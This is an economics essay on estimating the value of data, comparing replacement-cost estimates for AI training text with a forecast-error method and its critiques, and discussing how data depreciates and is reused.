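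A rough calculation for Olmo 3 shows why the amounts are so large. Its 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens are about 4.4 trillion words. If a person writes 1,000 words an hour and earns $10 an hour, each word costs one cent, and the whole text would cost about $44 billion to write.

Kandpal and Raffel use their estimates to argue that developers should pay the people whose work they train on, and that these payments should be the largest expense in making a model. The estimates are good evidence of how much labour developers didn't have to pay for, but much weaker evidence of what the text is worth to a developer, who would not have commissioned trillions of words at that price. The method also gives spam the same cost per word as a textbook.

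Replacement cost is especially misleading when many models share the same text. Suppose 30 models train on an archive that would cost $10 billion to write again. Assigning the full replacement cost to each model would total $300 billion, although people wrote the archive only once. Dividing the cost by 30 gives $333 million per model, a figure that falls each time another model trains on the archive. The number of models doesn't determine how much to pay the writers, and neither does the fact that most of them wrote for readers and had already got what they wanted from it. As with the experiments behind the Protein Data Bank, it is unclear how much of the original cost belongs to the later use.

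### Inferring data from forecast errors

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, start from the results of using data instead of its costs. They assume that firms use data to predict things such as demand, costs and the effect of advertising, and that a firm with better data will also predict its own sales better. They use sales forecasts because many listed companies publish one early in the year, so outsiders can check how accurate it was. They don't claim that forecasting sales is the main use of data.

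The estimate has five steps:

1. **Measure the errors.** Bhutani and colleagues compare 12,525 annual forecasts by US companies with actual sales. The median squared error is 0.0023, which corresponds to missing by about 5%.
2. **Compare them with public information.** They predict each company's sales, relative to its assets, from the previous year's figure, which anybody could look up.
3. **Convert the errors into a stock of data.** The stock is one divided by the squared error, leaving out the part of the error that nobody could have foreseen. For a typical firm, this gives 159 for the public prediction (1 ÷ 0.0063) and 563 for the firm's own forecast (about 1 ÷ 0.0018). The difference of 404 is the firm's private data.
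4. **Relate the errors to profits.** When a firm's squared error falls by 1%, its gross profit is 0.011% higher. Going from the public prediction to the firm's own forecast cuts the error by 71%, which is worth about 1.4% of gross profit.
5. **Turn this into money.** A model of a firm gives its value with and without the data it gained that year. The difference is about $700 per employee a year, in 2002 dollars.

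The model also allows for reverse causation, since a more profitable firm has more transactions and so collects more data. A 1% higher profit is associated with a 0.43% lower forecast error the next year.

Bhutani and colleagues then double the $700 to $1,400, because the national accounts miss both the firm's investment in data and part of the customer's consumption. A firm that wants customers' data has a reason to lower its prices, so customers get goods worth more than they pay. If somebody gives you a $1 lunch in exchange for data worth $1, the accounts record nothing, although buying the lunch and selling the data separately would have produced $2 of sales. Multiplying $1,400 by total US employment gives about 1.5% of GDP.

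The estimate would be about 0.1% rather than 1.5% if only the companies in the sample had valuable data, so most of it depends on assuming that data is worth as much per employee in a restaurant or a dental practice as in a listed company. Bhutani and colleagues checked this assumption by scaling up from the smallest fifth of their companies and got a figure above 1.5%, but even those companies are large enough to be on the stock market.

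The 1.5% stayed fairly stable for two decades while the yearly flow of new data roughly doubled, because data has diminishing returns. A firm that already forecasts well gains little from more of it. Diminishing returns also reduce the value of data reused from another firm. In an appendix based on limited information about Visa's data sales, Bhutani and colleagues estimate that bought data is worth about a quarter as much as equally precise data from a firm's own transactions, since the buyer adds it to what it already knows.

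### Objections to the 1.5%

Fernald, who discussed the paper at a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, admires the method but accepts only about a third of the result. Half of the 1.5% is the customers' discount, which Bhutani and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Fernald gives the example of a pharmacy that offers two $10 bottles of shampoo for the price of one to customers who use its loyalty card. The pharmacy gets the data, and the accounts correctly record two bottles at $5 each, so no consumption is missing. Some payments for data, such as free online maps, are missing from the accounts, but other researchers have measured those directly.

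That leaves 0.75%, which Fernald thinks is still too high because the public prediction is out of date. It uses only the previous year's sales, whereas companies publish their forecasts a few weeks or months into the new year. By February 2008, the most common month for that year's forecasts, retail sales, orders and employment were already visibly shrinking. A prediction from 2007 sales missed the recession, so the method credited the companies with a burst of investment in private data.

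If newer public information raised the public stock of data from 159 to 250, the private stock would fall from 404 to 313 with no change in the companies' forecasts. Fernald takes off a third to allow for this, which gives 0.5% of GDP, and calls the size of the discount subjective. I find the direction of the correction convincing, but learning its size would require redoing the calculation with up-to-date public information.

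In *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data*, Papanikolaou (2026) questions whether forecast errors measure data at all, because managers can have good data and use it badly. A study of Italian firms found that managers underreact to news, while a study of US firms found that they overreact. Suppose a firm's data would allow a squared forecast error of 0.0018, but its managers are always 5% too optimistic. Their bias adds 0.0025 to the squared error, which reduces the firm's apparent stock of data from about 560 to about 230.

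The link between errors and profits may not be causal either. Good managers forecast better and also earn higher profits for many other reasons. Papanikolaou's comments led Bhutani and colleagues to compare each firm only with itself over time, which halved the estimated effect to the 0.011% they now use. The new estimate could still reflect a new chief executive, or a boom that is both profitable and easy to predict, rather than better data. Papanikolaou suggests studying changes that affect a firm's data but not its management, such as new privacy laws.

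The method also assigns data the least value when forecasts fail. In 2020, the pandemic made sales so hard to predict that the estimated flow of new data fell almost to zero. But avoiding a disastrous mistake in such a year may be worth more than a slightly better forecast in a normal one. Papanikolaou argues that by scaling everything to the typical firm, the paper may discard the rare large errors where data matters most.

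Bhutani and colleagues defend their approach against cost-based methods on the grounds that firms in industries with more data workers make better forecasts but don't earn higher gross profits. This suggests that spending on data staff is a poor guide to what data is worth. The test is weak because it assigns every firm the average share of data workers in its industry. Papanikolaou adds that good managers may both hire more data workers and forecast better.

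The 0.5% and the BEA's 3% can't be added, because some of the databases that the BEA counts at cost presumably help firms make the forecasts behind the 0.5%. Fernald sees those forecasts as one use of data among many, so it makes sense that the 0.5% is smaller. Neither estimate contains the other, since the BEA covers only digital records, while a good forecast may draw partly on a conversation with a customer.

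### Depreciation and later reuse

Bhutani and colleagues estimate that a typical firm's private data loses 76% of its precision in a year. Fernald gives a range of 75% to 80%, and remarks that data lost this quickly is more like a supply that a firm uses up than a machine. The BEA assumes that data has a service life of five years, the same as software, and writes off a third of its value each year. The table shows how much is left if a firm stops collecting data. In Bhutani and colleagues' model, the rate of loss slows as the stock of data shrinks.

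| Years later | Their model | BEA's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 67% |
| 2 | 10% | 44% |
| 3 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 2% | 13% |

If the 76% annual loss of precision is right, data has to be reused quickly. Sales records that a firm passes to another team after a year keep about a quarter of their original precision, and after three years almost none. Reusing data at the same time as its first use avoids this loss, which favours firms that can put data into many products at once.

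The 76% describes a particular use, however. In the model, depreciation depends on how fast the thing the firm wants to predict is changing:

depreciation = 1 − 1 ÷ (ρ² + σ² × stock of data)

Here ρ is the share of this year's situation that carries over to the next, and σ² is the size of the new shocks. A typical firm has a ρ of 0.815 and a σ² of 0.0063, which gives depreciation of 76%. Veldkamp's earlier article contrasts orders in a financial market, which change constantly, with customers' postcodes, which stay the same for years. The shape of a protein doesn't change, so ρ is 1, σ² is 0 and depreciation is 0. Writing off a third of the value every year would have left the Protein Data Bank's first structures worth practically nothing by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them.

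A new use can also restart data's depreciation. Under any depreciation rate based on their original purpose, Spirit Airlines' emails and chats would have been worth nothing once the airline shut down, but Google still wanted them as a record of office work, which changes much more slowly than ticket sales. For AI training, the relevant rate is usually the one for the new purpose, and nobody knows that rate until someone finds the purpose.

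### Value outside the firm that holds the data

Fernald points out that Google uses data mainly for things other than predicting its own revenue. The company's whole business runs on data, and the forecasting method leaves most of this out. The same is true of AI products. Papanikolaou mentions Klarna, a payments company that trains customer service agents on its data to save on staff. An agent that handles complaints well doesn't make Klarna's sales forecasts more accurate, so Bhutani and colleagues' method would probably miss the gain. The BEA's method would count the cost of recording the data once, whether or not Klarna trained anything on it.

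*Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* tries to capture more of this by estimating the profits firms earn from data beyond what they spend on it. It puts them at more than 2% of US GDP. Part of these profits comes from knowing more than competitors and customers do, so some of the money is a transfer rather than a gain to the economy.

Bhutani and colleagues argue that their own method partly avoids this problem, because if two firms use data to take customers from each other, better forecasts won't raise their combined profits. This holds only if both firms' forecasts improve together. If only one firm's forecasts improve, its profit rises at the other's expense, and the regression counts the transfer as value created by data.

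Sharing has the opposite effect, since it creates gains that none of these estimates would count as part of the data's value. Suppose a firm spends 100 on a dataset and publishes it. Ten other firms each use it to build an AI product and earn 30, and each product gives customers benefits worth 20 more than they pay. The total benefit is 500, but the cost-based estimate is 100, the market price is zero, and the publisher's own forecasts are no better. GDP would include what customers pay for the ten products, but statisticians would record it as the output of the ten firms, with no link to the dataset.
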